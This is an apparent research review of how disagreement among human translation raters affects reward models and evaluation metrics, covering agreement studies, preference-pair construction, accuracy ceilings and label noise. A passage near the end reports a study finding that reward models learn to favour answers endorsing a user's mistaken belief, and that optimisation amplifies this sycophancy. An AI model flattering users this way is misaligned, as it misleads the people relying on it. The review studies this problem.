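To fill this gap, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) ran a follow-up, *Beyond Prompts*, in which three professionals independently annotated each of 600 English-Russian translations (two per source passage). All the annotators were trained in RATE and attended a session to discuss difficult examples. The professionals then spent a median of 14 minutes on each segment. Native Russian speakers without translation training annotated the same texts with RATE and took about 5 minutes. The team compared everyone's annotations with the same two sets of professional annotations.

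| Agreement with a professional | F1, any overlapping mark | Which translation is better |
|---|---|---|
| WMT annotators | 0.21 | 43% |
| Non-translators, one translation at a time | 0.38 | 65% |
| Non-translators, two at a time | 0.43 | 68% |
| Another professional, two at a time | 0.46 | 75% |

The WMT annotators probably fell below 50% because they marked so few errors that many pairs tied. The large gap between them and everyone else supports the view that hurried work produces much of the disagreement in public ratings. The gap between professionals and non-translators is smaller, and could come from differences in either training or time taken.

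Even under these conditions, two professionals disagreed in a quarter of cases about which translation was better. The team had deliberately chosen passages whose two translations were hard to rank, so agreement would probably be higher on an ordinary sample. But developers often need labels for close pairs, since two answers from the same model can be similar in quality. Asking narrower questions did not raise agreement. The professionals agreed 67% of the time on which translation was more accurate and 70% of the time on which was more fluent.

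### Comparing translations side by side

An annotator who marks translations one at a time can be inconsistent without noticing. If two translations contain the same clumsy phrase and the annotator marks it in only one, the scores will show a preference that the annotator does not hold. Song and colleagues tried to prevent this by showing annotators two translations of the same text together.

The experiment used WMT23 news texts and ten pairs of systems of similar quality, five for each language direction. The same three professionals rated each item in three ways: ordinary MQM on one translation at a time, MQM on two translations side by side, and a simple comparison in which they chose the better translation or declared a tie without marking errors.

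| Chinese to English / English to German | MQM, one at a time | MQM, side by side | Comparison only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator marks a shared error in both translations | 27% / 45% | 68% / 79% | – |
| Alpha on which translation is better | 0.22 / 0.23 | 0.25 / 0.36 | 0.24 / 0.24 |
| Share of pairs that tie | 7% / 7% | 17% / 12% | 19% / 16% |

The annotators became far more consistent with themselves, but their agreement with each other improved much less. If uneven marking caused most of the disagreement between annotators, alpha should have risen much more, at least for Chinese-to-English translation. Ties also became more common, which suggests some preferences in ordinary MQM data were accidental results of uneven marking.

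Other factors may have contributed to the improvement. The ordinary MQM ratings dated from 2023 and the side-by-side ones from 2024. Annotators also became more consistent across translations they had not seen together, from 27% to 47% in Chinese to English and from 46% to 64% in English to German. Song and colleagues think that comparing translations sharpened the annotators' standards overall, but another year of practice might have had the same effect. The team also excluded one Chinese-English annotator who had marked unusually many errors, which removed over 40% of the segments in that direction. They write that the side-by-side methods do not significantly increase agreement among experts.

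Of the three, the comparison without error marking is closest to how developers collect preference pairs. It costs about a third less than ordinary MQM. Its alpha of 0.24 is barely higher than that of ordinary MQM, so the disagreement is not just a by-product of an elaborate marking scheme.

Studies of other languages also found modest gains. When Zouhar and colleagues showed English-Japanese translators three translations at once instead of one, the average difference between two translators' scores fell from 20.0 points to 17.0, and the time per segment fell from 78 seconds to 54. With four translations on the screen, the difference was 19.0. In their smaller trial, clearer guidelines, a tutorial and a labelled scale reduced the difference between translators' scores from 15.9 to 13.4. A small drawback of comparison is that a translation tended to score about half a point lower when a stronger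 one was on the screen. In the Russian study, showing the non-translators two translations at once raised their agreement with professionals from 65% to 68%.

### Missed errors and differences in judgement

The revision experiment allows a rough estimate of how many unmatched marks are errors the other annotator missed. Almaghout and colleagues found that only about half of one annotator's marks in the WMT23 data had a counterpart in another's, but Riley's translators kept or adjusted 75% to 79% of a colleague's marks when they saw them. So about a quarter of all marks are ones a colleague would accept on seeing them but would not make unprompted. Most of these are probably missed errors.

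Anchoring makes this estimate too high. The revisers deleted only 82% of the planted errors in Chinese to English and 71% in English to German. If they were equally reluctant to delete a colleague's marks that they thought were wrong, they disagreed with about 30% of those marks, though they deleted only 21% to 25%. On that assumption, a second translator would find about half of the errors independently, accept another fifth on seeing them, and reject the remaining 30%. The rejected share could be larger, since a colleague's doubtful mark is more persuasive than a mark on random words. Some of the rejected marks are slips, since translators also deleted about 10% of their own marks.

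Disputes about severity are harder to attribute to oversight, and they persisted among the professionals who spent 14 minutes on a segment. When one of them rated an error as major (4 or 5 on the RATE scale), another had marked the same place 65% of the time, but had also rated it 3 or higher only 54% of the time. In the 11% that makes up the difference, the second professional considered the problem slight. Some of those overlapping marks may refer to different faults. The rest are burrata cases, which more time would not settle.

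The second professional marked nothing for the remaining 35% of major errors. They may have missed the error or thought the wording acceptable. In a smaller experiment by Popov and colleagues, professionals annotated 600 other translations, then revised their annotations after reading an error report produced by several language models. Total marks rose from 5.60 to 7.04 per segment, but major errors marked rose only from 1.00 to 1.11. On the main test set, the same combination of models had marked 82% of the places where a professional had found a major error, so the reports should have exposed most of the major errors the professionals had missed.

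Careful professionals, then, seem to miss mainly minor errors. They may also have accepted some serious errors as only minor, since the models tended to give milder ratings than the professionals. Anchoring is also a concern, and the team did not check whether the added errors were real. A different group of professionals, who saw the reports before they started, marked only 6.00 errors per segment.

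Much of the disagreement in quick, single-pass annotation therefore comes from missed errors, many of which translators can catch with a second pass or more time. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether a doubtful phrase is an error and how much a recognised error matters. On close pairs, it still leads two careful professionals to choose different translations about a quarter of the time.

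## What models trained on translators' ratings learn

Developers train models on translation ratings even though the raters often disagree. With enough examples, a model may average out the raters' random mistakes. It may also learn habits the raters share, or have trouble learning anything consistent because raters apply different standards.

### Scores and choices from student raters

*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) compared scores with pairwise choices as training data for a reward model. The raters were university students fluent in German and English, not professional translators. Sixteen students scored 800 German-to-English translations of TED talk sentences on a scale from 1 to 5. Fourteen saw the same translations in 400 pairs and chose the better one in each pair or declared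 no preference.

| | Scores | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Alpha between raters, after adjusting for each rater's use of the scale | 0.28 | – |
| Alpha of raters with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Correlation of the reward model with closeness to a human translation | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| BLEU of a translation system trained on the rewards | 28.1 | 27.8 |

The students agreed with each other about as well on choices as on scores. The team could improve the scores by giving every student's scores the same mean and spread, which removes differences in harshness, but they had no such correction for choices. Students were more consistent with themselves when choosing than when scoring, but the difference was not statistically significant.

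The team trained one reward model to predict the average adjusted score and another, using the Bradley-Terry formula, to predict the share of students who preferred each translation. On 1,314 new translations, the rewards learned from scores more closely tracked the number of edits needed to make each translation match a human one. They also worked better for training a translation system, which started at 27.0 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

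The students' disagreement seems to have done little damage. Reward models trained on automatic scores, which have no rater noise, raised BLEU to 28.2 and 27.8, almost the same as models trained on human labels. Keeping only the eight most self-consistent scorers raised alpha from 0.28 to 0.51, but the reward model's correlation rose only from 0.22 to 0.23.

The human labels were a small part of the training data. To prevent overfitting, Kreutzer and colleagues added 90,000 other translations with automatic scores and drew about 80% of the training batches from them. Their tests measured similarity to a human translation, not whether people liked the result. Scores may have outperformed choices partly because 800 scored translations carry more information than 400 compared pairs.

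### Turning expert scores into preference pairs

Tan and Monz (2025), in *ReMedy*, also trained a reward model on translation ratings, but made their preference pairs from existing scores. They took two translations of the same text from earlier WMT data and labelled the one with the better human score as preferred. ReMedy is used as a metric, a model that scores translations automatically.

Tan and Monz count a pair only if its scores differ by a minimum amount. For ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, which WMT collected largely from non-experts, the minimum was 25 points. For MQM it was only 0.1 out of 25, the weight of one minor punctuation error. They argue that MQM annotations are finer-grained and that even punctuation errors can affect quality.

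A second expert can easily reverse such a pair. For example, one expert might compare two German translations and find a misplaced opening quotation mark in translation A and no errors in translation B. A scores 0.1 and B scores 0, so B is preferred. A second expert marks the same quotation mark but also finds one phrase in B a little stiff and records a minor style error. B now scores 1, so A is preferred, even though the experts agree about the only clear error in either text and differ only on whether one phrase is slightly awkward.

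ReMedy's training formula takes some account of how small the difference is. For each pair, training tries to minimise

loss = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse) − m)

where r is the reward, m is the difference between the two human scores, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). With m at zero, this is ordinary Bradley-Terry training. A larger m demands a wider gap between the rewards. When the two rewards are equal, the strength with which training pushes them apart is σ(m). On raw MQM scores, that is 0.52 for the misplaced quotation mark, 0.71 for the second expert's reversed pair, and 0.99 for a pair separated by one major error. A trivial difference therefore starts with more than half the pull of a serious one.

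ReMedy still performed very well on the expert ratings from WMT22. The first column below gives the share of pairs of translation systems that each metric put in the same order as the experts. The second gives the share for pairs of individual translations of the same text.

| Metric | Systems | Individual translations |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-22, 0.5 billion parameters, trained to predict scores | 82.8% | 54.5% |
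| ReMedy, 0.5 billion parameters | 85.8% | 55.4% |
| MetricX-XXL, 13 billion parameters, trained to predict scores | 85.0% | 58.8% |
| ReMedy, 9 billion parameters | 91.2% | 58.9% |

On the WMT24 expert ratings, ReMedy matched the experts on 60.2% of individual comparisons, against 58.5% for the best competing metric. When Tan and Monz replaced another metric with ReMedy to guide the training of a translation model, the results improved slightly on every automatic measure they tried. They did not ask people to judge the new translations.

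A model can learn well from labels like these because many of the errors cancel. Even if a second expert would reverse four in ten of the pairs that differ by a comma, they would agree on the other six, and the model trains on many pairs. This is also one reason why accuracy is so much higher for systems than for individual translations. Errors that experts share don't cancel, so if most translators penalise a harmless turn of phrase, ReMedy will learn to penalise it too.

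These results do not show that the pairs with tiny differences helped, because Tan and Monz tested several parts of their method but not other values of the threshold. In their 2-billion-parameter model, adding the margin m raised accuracy on individual translations only from 54.9% to 55.2%, and lowered accuracy on systems from 90.9% to 89.8%. The comparison between the two small metrics does not isolate the effect of training on pairs instead of scores, because their training data also differed. According to Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, COMET-22 was trained on WMT ratings up to 2019 and a separate corpus, while ReMedy also had the 2020 ratings.

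Kreutzer's team found scores more useful than choices, and Tan and Monz found the opposite. The two results may be compatible. If one expert scored both translations in a pair, that expert's general harshness doesn't affect the comparison. Kreutzer's team removed this harshness by adjusting the scores. In both studies, a model may have learned more once the researchers removed a difference between raters that was unrelated to the translations.

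### Rival standards or random errors

Some disagreement may be more systematic. If one group of translators consistently calls an error major and another calls it minor, a model might learn each group's standard. Iakivchuk (2026) argues in *Using Model Disagreement to Identify Unstable Regions in MT Evaluation* that expert severity labels contain competing standards of this kind.

The data were 34,192 machine-translated segments from commercial translation work, in more than 20 language varieties. Each segment was labelled none, minor or major, according to the worst error that professional evaluators had marked in it. Iakivchuk trained a first classifier, based on GPT-4o, on about 30% of the segments and ran it on another 55%. Its predictions matched the human label on about 60% of that 55%. Iakivchuk then trained a second classifier on the matched segments and a third on the mismatched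 ones, holding back some of each group for testing. A further 15% of the data, which Iakivchuk did not sort into matched and mismatched segments, served as a general test.

| Accuracy on | Matched segments | Mismatched segments | Unsorted segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | – | – | 0.617 |
| Trained on matched segments | 0.913 | 0.208 | 0.625 |
| Trained on mismatched segments | 0.152 | 0.534 | 0.283 |

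Each of the two later classifiers did much better on its own kind of segment but failed on the other. Iakivchuk concludes that the two parts contain "internally coherent but mutually incompatible" ways of judging severity.

Random errors could produce much the same table. Suppose there are 3,000 segments, 1,000 at each level of severity, and every annotator accepts the same standard. They apply it correctly to 60% of the segments at each level. On the rest they slip, and choose one of the two wrong labels at random. Suppose also that the first classifier has learned the shared standard perfectly. Sorting the segments by whether its prediction matches the human label gives this:

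| Correct severity | Human labels, matched part | Human labels, mismatched part |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 none | 200 minor, 200 major |
| Minor | 600 minor | 200 none, 200 major |
| Major | 600 major | 200 none, 200 minor |

A classifier trained on the matched part gets only correct labels, so it learns the standard and scores 1.00 on new matched segments. It scores 0 on mismatched segments because the sorting removed every correct label from them. A classifier trained on the mismatched part learns that a faultless segment is never "none" and that a serious error is never "major". The best it can do is pick one of the two remaining labels, so it scores 0.50 on mismatched segments and 0 on matched ones.

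| | Random errors only | Iakivchuk's result |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on matched, tested on matched | 1.00 | 0.913 |
| Trained on matched, tested on mismatched | 0 | 0.208 |
| Trained on matched, tested on unsorted | 0.60 | 0.625 |
| Trained on mismatched, tested on mismatched | 0.50 | 0.534 |
| Trained on mismatched, tested on matched | 0 | 0.152 |
| Trained on mismatched, tested on unsorted | 0.20 | 0.283 |

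The example has no competing standards, yet its figures are close to the real ones, which are less extreme because actual classifiers are imperfect. In the matched part, the human label is always the same as the first classifier's prediction, so the 0.913 measures how often the second classifier agrees with the first. In the mismatched part, the second classifier can be right only where it disagrees with the first. Two models trained on different samples will disagree fairly often on borderline segments.

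The third classifier's score of 0.534 is particularly hard to reconcile with a single coherent rival standard. A classifier that had only learned to avoid the first classifier's answer, and guessed between the other two labels, would score 0.50. If the mismatched labels followed a rival standard as easy to learn as the main one, the third classifier should have scored much closer to 0.913, even with about a third less training data. Mistakes between neighbouring levels could also raise its score above 0.50, since an annotator who misjudges a faultless segment is more likely to label it minor than major.

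Iakivchuk anticipates the objection that the sorting created the pattern, and gives three replies. One is that sorting by correctness does not guarantee a learnable pattern in the matched part, but only makes any consistent pattern more likely to end up there. However, a GPT-4o classifier has already predicted every matched label correctly, so another GPT-4o classifier should learn them easily.

Iakivchuk also argues that if the split reflected only the first classifier's bias, the third classifier should still have learned something compatible with the matched part. In the random-error example it cannot, because none of its training labels agree with the first classifier's. The third classifier scored 0.152 on matched segments, well below the one-third expected from blind guessing, which suggests it had learned to avoid the first classifier's answers.

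The third reply uses the classifiers' confidence, measured as the gap in probability between their top two labels. The classifier trained on matched segments was often confident but wrong on mismatched ones. If the mismatched segments were simply hard, every classifier should have had low confidence on them, so this is good evidence that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. It isn't evidence against random labelling errors, because a clear segment with a mistaken label would produce the same result. The classifier trained on mismatched segments was also often wrong on mismatched segments when its confidence was highest, which is surprising if it had learned a coherent standard.

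The mismatches may not be random, since a strict minority and a lenient minority among the annotators could produce similar figures. Iakivchuk accepts that the mismatched part is probably a mixture, that the split depends on one classifier, and that it does not show what causes the disagreement. The Weibo and Japanese studies are better evidence for lasting differences in standards, because translators in them agreed with themselves much more than with each other.

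Knowing who gave each label would help to separate the explanations. Suppose ten annotators each labelled 300 of the 3,000 segments in the example. If the mismatches are slips, each annotator will have about 120, half too harsh and half too lenient. A careless annotator will have more, still in both directions. If an annotator has a stricter standard, nearly all of their mismatches will be too harsh. A developer could also give the classifier each annotator's identity and test whether this improves its predictions of that person's labels on new segments. Asking annotators to label some segments again would help too.

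Iakivchuk used one label per segment and pooled all languages. The share of mismatches varied by language, from 31% for European Portuguese to 44% for European Spanish. Different annotators could explain this, but so could harder texts or a classifier that is weaker in some languages.

Iakivchuk recommends using disagreement between a model and an annotator to select segments for review. That is sensible under either explanation, but deleting the mismatched labels is riskier. The classifier trained only on matched segments scored 0.625 on unsorted data, hardly better than the first classifier's 0.617. A developer who also deleted the mismatches from the test data would report an accuracy of about 0.91 for a model that predicts ordinary expert labels about as well as before.

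### Models that agree with people as well as people agree with each other

Some models now match human ratings about as closely as a second person does. *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (Proietti, Perrella and Navigli, 2025) treated one set of MQM ratings as correct and compared automatic metrics and other people's ratings against it. It included only segments for which no rater contributed to more than one set, because raters' agreement with themselves would have inflated the human scores. The table gives the percentage of individual comparisons on which each metric or set of human ratings matched the chosen set.

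| Test set | Other human MQM ratings | A leading metric |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, English to German | 58.9, 56.8 | 51.7 (BLEURT-20) |
| 2020, Chinese to English | 55.7, 52.8 | 50.6 (BLEURT-0.2) |
| 2022, English to German | 61.1, 55.6 | 59.3 (MetricX-23) |
| 2022, English to Chinese | 47.6, 47.1 | 48.4 (MetricX-23) |
| 2023, English to German | 58.4, 57.7, 46.7 | 62.5 (MetricX-23, no reference) |
| 2023, Chinese to English | 52.9, 51.7 | 54.6 (XCOMET) |

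Humans were clearly ahead of the metrics on the 2020 data but behind them on the 2023 data. Proietti and colleagues still think it is too early to say that metrics have reached human level. The 2023 English-German comparison uses only 145 source segments, and some of the human ratings may have been poor. The accuracy measure also tends to favour metrics because their scores are more finely graded than people's. Most importantly, a metric may rank higher because it has learned the style of the particular raters who supplied the reference ratings.

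Proietti's team found evidence that a metric can agree with human raters without checking whether a translation's meaning is right. One metric they tested uses only the translation, not the source text, so it can measure fluency but not accuracy. It ranked translation systems about as well as one set of human ESA ratings did, and ranked individual translations better. They suggest that the translations in the test may have differed mainly in small matters of fluency.

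The WMT25 evaluation that Lavie and colleagues describe included a similar metric. Across 14 language pairs, it matched the human order of individual translations 49.4% of the time. GPT-4.1, which had access to the source text, matched it 48.9% of the time, and a simple count of letter sequences shared with a human translation matched it 55.4% of the time. Yet GPT-4.1 was the best at ranking whole translation systems. High agreement with humans on one of these tasks is therefore a poor predictor of agreement on the other, and neither shows which features of the text affect a metric's scores.

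Almaghout and colleagues compared human annotators with four general-purpose language models that they had not trained on the ratings. For each model, they replaced each round of human annotation in turn with the model's annotation and recalculated alpha on the scores. On web text in 70 language pairs, the results depended heavily on the model.

| | Agrees with humans significantly better than they do with each other | Significantly worse |
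|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25 pairs | 7 pairs |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25 pairs | 11 pairs |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 pairs | 18 pairs |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3 pairs | 55 pairs |

Gemini did best where the humans agreed least. It was ahead in 20 of the 32 language pairs without English and behind in 2, while in the 38 pairs with English it was ahead in 5 and behind in 5. Poor human annotation can produce such a lead. Suppose a careful annotator and a careless one have an alpha of 0.1 with each other, and a model has an alpha of 0.5 with the careful annotator and 0.1 with the careless one. The model's average is 0.3, three times the human figure, though it agrees with the careless annotator no better than the careful one does. The model may well be more reliable than the careless annotator, but the comparison does not show that it is as good as the careful one. Almaghout and colleagues also warn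 against replacing humans because of such results.

Translators and models can also give the same score for different reasons. If a translator marks a wrong date as a major error, and a model instead marks a correct but unusual word as one, both give the translation a score of 5. Comparing the text they marked shows the difference. Almaghout and colleagues report that the best automatic systems in the WMT25 task on finding errors had a character F1 of 9% to 13%, against 47% for humans. In their own tests on that year's ESA data, the four language models' agreement with human annotators was 0.16 to 0.18, compared with 0.43 between the annotators.

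The models were closest to the humans on major errors. On the WMT23 data, Gemini's F1 with human annotators was 0.43 for major errors, compared with 0.45 between humans. For minor errors it was 0.17, compared with 0.33 between humans. A reward model built on such a language model might therefore separate good translations from bad ones but be much less reliable when comparing translations of similar quality, where minor errors often decide which is better.

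A model can agree with each expert more often than the experts agree with each other and still be wrong. Suppose that on every one of 100 pairs, 70% of experts would choose one translation and 30% the other. Two experts picked at random would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the pairs, while a model that always gives the more popular answer would agree with any one expert on 70%. If most experts overlooked a mistranslation in 20 of those pairs because the faulty version reads better, the model would be wrong on all 20, and its agreement rate would still be 70%.

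Sometimes the instructions make the right score clear, and models still agree on a wrong one. The language models and the human annotators were both told to give zero to Egyptian Arabic translations written in the wrong variety of Arabic. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, but all four models tended to score these highly because they were otherwise accurate.

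## How disagreement limits the measured accuracy of a reward model

A developer usually tests a reward model on labelled pairs of answers held back from training. The model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the higher reward to the answer the labeller chose. When experts disagree about a pair, no model can match all of them, so accuracy has a ceiling below 100%. The rate at which experts agree is a rough guide to that ceiling.

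### Deriving the ceiling

Take one pair of answers, A and B, and let p be the share of experts who prefer A. Two experts picked at random both choose A with probability p² and both choose B with probability (1 − p)², so

chance that two experts agree = p² + (1 − p)²

The model has no information about which expert will supply the test label. Its best policy is always to pick the more popular answer, which gives

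best possible accuracy = max(p, 1 − p)

In the earlier example, where experts split 70 to 30 on every pair, these figures were 58% and 70%.

Developers rarely know p for each pair. At most they know a, the average agreement over all pairs. Different mixes of easy and disputed pairs can produce the same a but have different ceilings, so a only gives a range:

a ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

The upper end applies when experts split in the same proportion on every pair. Then a = p² + (1 − p)², where p is the larger share, and solving for p gives the formula on the right. The ceiling is lower if the split varies between pairs, because when some pairs move towards unanimity and others towards an even split, with average agreement unchanged, the best model loses more accuracy on the more evenly split pairs than it gains on the others.

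The lower end applies when experts are either unanimous or evenly split on every pair. Those are the only pairs on which the best model matches an expert exactly as often as another expert would.

| Average agreement | Ceiling if all pairs are unanimous or evenly split | Ceiling if all pairs have the same split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 0.63 (26% of pairs unanimous) | 0.755 |
| 0.73 | 0.73 (46% of pairs unanimous) | 0.84 |

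Real data will fall between these extremes. If experts split 90 to 10 on 37% of the pairs and 60 to 40 on the rest, two experts will agree 63% of the time, and the ceiling on a reward model's measured accuracy is 71%.

Both agreement rates are realistic. Yan's six translators agreed on 62% of their pairs. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives 63% agreement between researchers and annotators on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's large public dataset of choices between chatbot answers. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites a rate of 73% for annotators who compared responses to general instructions.

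The derivation assumes two options with no ties, experts who work independently, and test labels from the same pool of experts as the agreement figure. The HH-RLHF figure violates the last assumption because it compares researchers with hired annotators. Translators who start from the same AI marks don't work independently, so their agreement would make the ceiling look too high.

Agreement between annotators is the ceiling only at the lower end of the range, though many researchers have treated it as the ceiling in general. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested the general claim by simulation. Two simulated annotators gave yes-or-no labels at random, with a probability that depended on one feature of each item. The annotators' F1 with each other averaged 0.58, while a simple model trained on their labels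 had an F1 of 0.67 with them. Because the two labels were about equally common, F1 here is close to plain agreement, and 0.67 falls within the formula's range of 0.58 to 0.70. The model could still score higher than the annotators' agreement when they had different thresholds for saying yes, but not when it lacked too much of the information they used.

### Agreement figures that do not fit the formula

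Kappa cannot replace the raw agreement *a* in the formula because kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three annotators sorted benchmark questions into two classes. For one language, kappa was only 0.25, though any two annotators agreed on 89% of questions. Raw agreement of 0.89 puts the ceiling between 0.89 and 0.94. Using 0.25 instead would require the square root of a negative number, since two independent experts with two options agree at least half the time on average. In the earlier example of translators flagging major errors, kappa changed but raw agreement did not, so the ceiling range stayed the same.

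Character F1 ignores text that both annotators left unmarked, so it isn't the probability that two people make the same choice. Riley's values of about a third would also put a negative number under the square root.

Applying the formula to three-way ranking agreement is more misleading because the result is often believable. Suppose that on every pair, 70% of experts prefer A, 15% prefer B and 15% call it a tie. Two experts agree 53.5% of the time, and the formula gives an upper limit of 63% on accuracy, but a model that always picks A matches 70% of experts. Dropping the ties does not fix this, because the remaining pairs are probably clearer than the full set.

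Even a suitable agreement figure is only an estimate. In *Counting on Consensus*, James (2026) recommends reporting agreement with confidence intervals, and a ceiling should have one too. For another language in *Gold vs. Translation*, agreement was 0.77 with an interval from 0.71 to 0.83, so the ceiling could be from 0.71 to 0.91.

### Test labels from several experts

Testing against the majority verdict of three experts, rather than one expert's verdict, can raise the ceiling. If a share p of experts prefers A, the majority of three prefers A with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). When p is 0.755 on every pair, this is 0.85, so the ceiling rises from about 76% to 85% even though the experts agree no more often. With five experts it reaches 90%. But on an evenly split pair, the majority is equally likely to prefer either option. If all the disagreement comes from such pairs, the ceiling stays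 at 63% however many experts vote.

It therefore helps to know which mix of pairs a dataset contains. Two or three labels per pair cannot show this. With an agreement of 0.63, three experts are unanimous on 44.5% of pairs whether every pair has the same split or all the disputed pairs are coin tosses. Four labels do help, because they divide two against two on 21% of pairs in the first case and 28% in the second. Estimating p for a single pair takes many more labels. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that getting within ten percentage points takes 28 to 97 labels when p is between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on p and the confidence required.

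*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) reports data from about 65,000 comparisons of summaries. Annotators agreed 72% of the time, and using the majority of three raised agreement to 77%. If the 77% compares one annotator with the majority of three others, the expected figure is 72% when all disputed pairs are evenly split and 78% when every pair has the same split. On that reading, most disputed pairs leaned one way, and the ceiling on a reward model's measured accuracy was near the top of its range. Some pairs were evenly split, however, including one on which 22 annotators divided 11 to 11.

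### Errors that average out and errors that do not

A ceiling on measured accuracy does not necessarily limit what a model can learn. Suppose every pair has a correct answer and each expert finds it 75.5% of the time, making errors independently. Two experts would then agree 63% of the time, and a perfect model would score only 75.5% against either of them. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) points out, however, that researchers can observe how often annotators agree but not how often they are right.

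A model can learn the correct order from such labels, because correct labels outnumber wrong ones three to one. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that the order is enough for choosing the best answer, even if the predicted probabilities are inaccurate. This assumes that annotators tend to choose the better answer.

Random errors still increase the number of labels needed to learn a preference. If random errors reverse 30% of labels, an answer that 90% of experts would prefer gets only 66% of the labels, and the fitted difference in reward falls from 2.2 to 0.66. In general, reversing a share e of the labels multiplies the preferred answer's margin above 50% by 1 − 2e. To detect a slight preference as reliably as without errors, a developer needs about 6 times as many labels when e is 30%, 25 times as many at 40%, and 100 times as many at 45%,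 while at 50% no number of labels is enough.

Other errors remain no matter how many labels a developer collects. Reidsma and Carletta found in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* that unreliable labels do little harm to machine learning when the disagreement looks like random noise. When the disagreement has a pattern, the model learns the pattern, and its test results overstate its accuracy because the test labels share it.

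The simplest case is a bias that most annotators share. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses what happens when annotators favour answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief. The reward model learns to favour such answers, and optimising against its scores makes them more common. Suppose 30% of a chatbot's answers endorse the user's mistake, and the reward model scores all of these above the rest. A developer who generates four answers and keeps the one with the highest reward will get an endorsement 76% of the time. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement and that this changed the trained models' behaviour in every configuration they tried.

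The error rate can also depend on the pair, as *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) assumes in its model of reversed labels. Suppose two translations contain equally serious mistranslations, one obvious and one hidden in fluent prose, and experts compare each with the same correct translation. The translation with the obvious error loses 95% of the time and the one with the hidden error 60%. The correct translation still ranks first in both comparisons, but the rewards for the faulty translations are 2.9 and 0.4 lower, so training a system on these rewards strongly favors replacing obvious errors with hidden ones. If experts missed the hidden error so often that most preferred the faulty translation, additional labels would only reinforce the wrong order.

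Some labels may not reflect any settled preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes stable preferences from weak ones that depend on how the question is asked, and from answers that reflect no preference. In an experiment with 50 online participants, Wu showed people an answer they had rejected, told them they had chosen it, and asked why. They did not notice the switch in 91% of 200 trials. This does not prove that their original choices were arbitrary, and the participants were not experts. But if annotators have no firm view, the layout or wording of the task can influence their choices and may push many of them the same way.

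### When the learned reward matches no expert

Experts can disagree without anyone making a mistake. Suppose translation A is accurate but stiff, B is a little loose but reads very well, and C is looser than B and reads slightly less well. Fifty-five percent of the experts put accuracy first and rank the translations A, B, C. The other 45% put fluency first and rank them B, C, A. Every expert applies their standard perfectly, and the developer compares all three pairs equally often.

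| Pair | Experts who prefer the first | Share predicted by the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 37% |
| A against C | 55% | 73% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The learned order is B, A, C, which no expert holds, and it puts B above A though most experts prefer A. This happens because a single score per answer cannot reproduce all three percentages. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) sets out a proof that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their average share of wins against the alternatives, a voting rule called Borda count. That share is 72.5% for B, 55% for A and 22.5% for C.

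The learned reward matches a random expert on 67% of comparisons, close to the ceiling of 70%, so the test score gives little sign of a problem. Collecting more labels would only give a more precise estimate of the sizes of the two groups of experts. A model given each expert's group could score 100%, so the ceiling applies only to models without that information.

B may be a reasonable compromise, since everyone ranks it first or second. Whether it is acceptable depends on who uses the translation. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives an example of an unacceptable compromise. A chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of the students who rate it are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income applicants. Training on their ratings makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most students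 slightly and hurts those who need the grant.

### Estimates of noise in preference datasets

Researchers often call a label "noisy" if they think it is wrong, but they rarely have a correct answer to check it against. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels to which a trained classifier assigns a low probability.

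| Dataset | Who labelled it | Flagged as possibly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP (Reddit answers) | People | 47.8% |

The last two figures almost certainly overstate how many labels are mistakes. If 47.8% of the SHP labels were random errors, no model could match more than about 52% of them. Yet *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) cites a reward model that disagreed with only 26.3% of SHP labels, and so matched 73.7%.

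The method may explain the discrepancy. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, exactly twice the 160,800 training pairs that Wu reports, so they seem to have treated each answer separately. An annotator would choose a mediocre answer over a bad one but not over a good one, so it is hard to tell from the answer alone whether it was chosen, even if the annotator made no mistakes.

The low figures are also uncertain. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compared the labels in UltraFeedback and HelpSteer with the scores of an independent reward model and found that they often disagreed. Most pairs in HelpSteer had two answers with similar scores. The reward model agreed more with labels for code, perhaps because missing features and syntax errors are easier to recognise.

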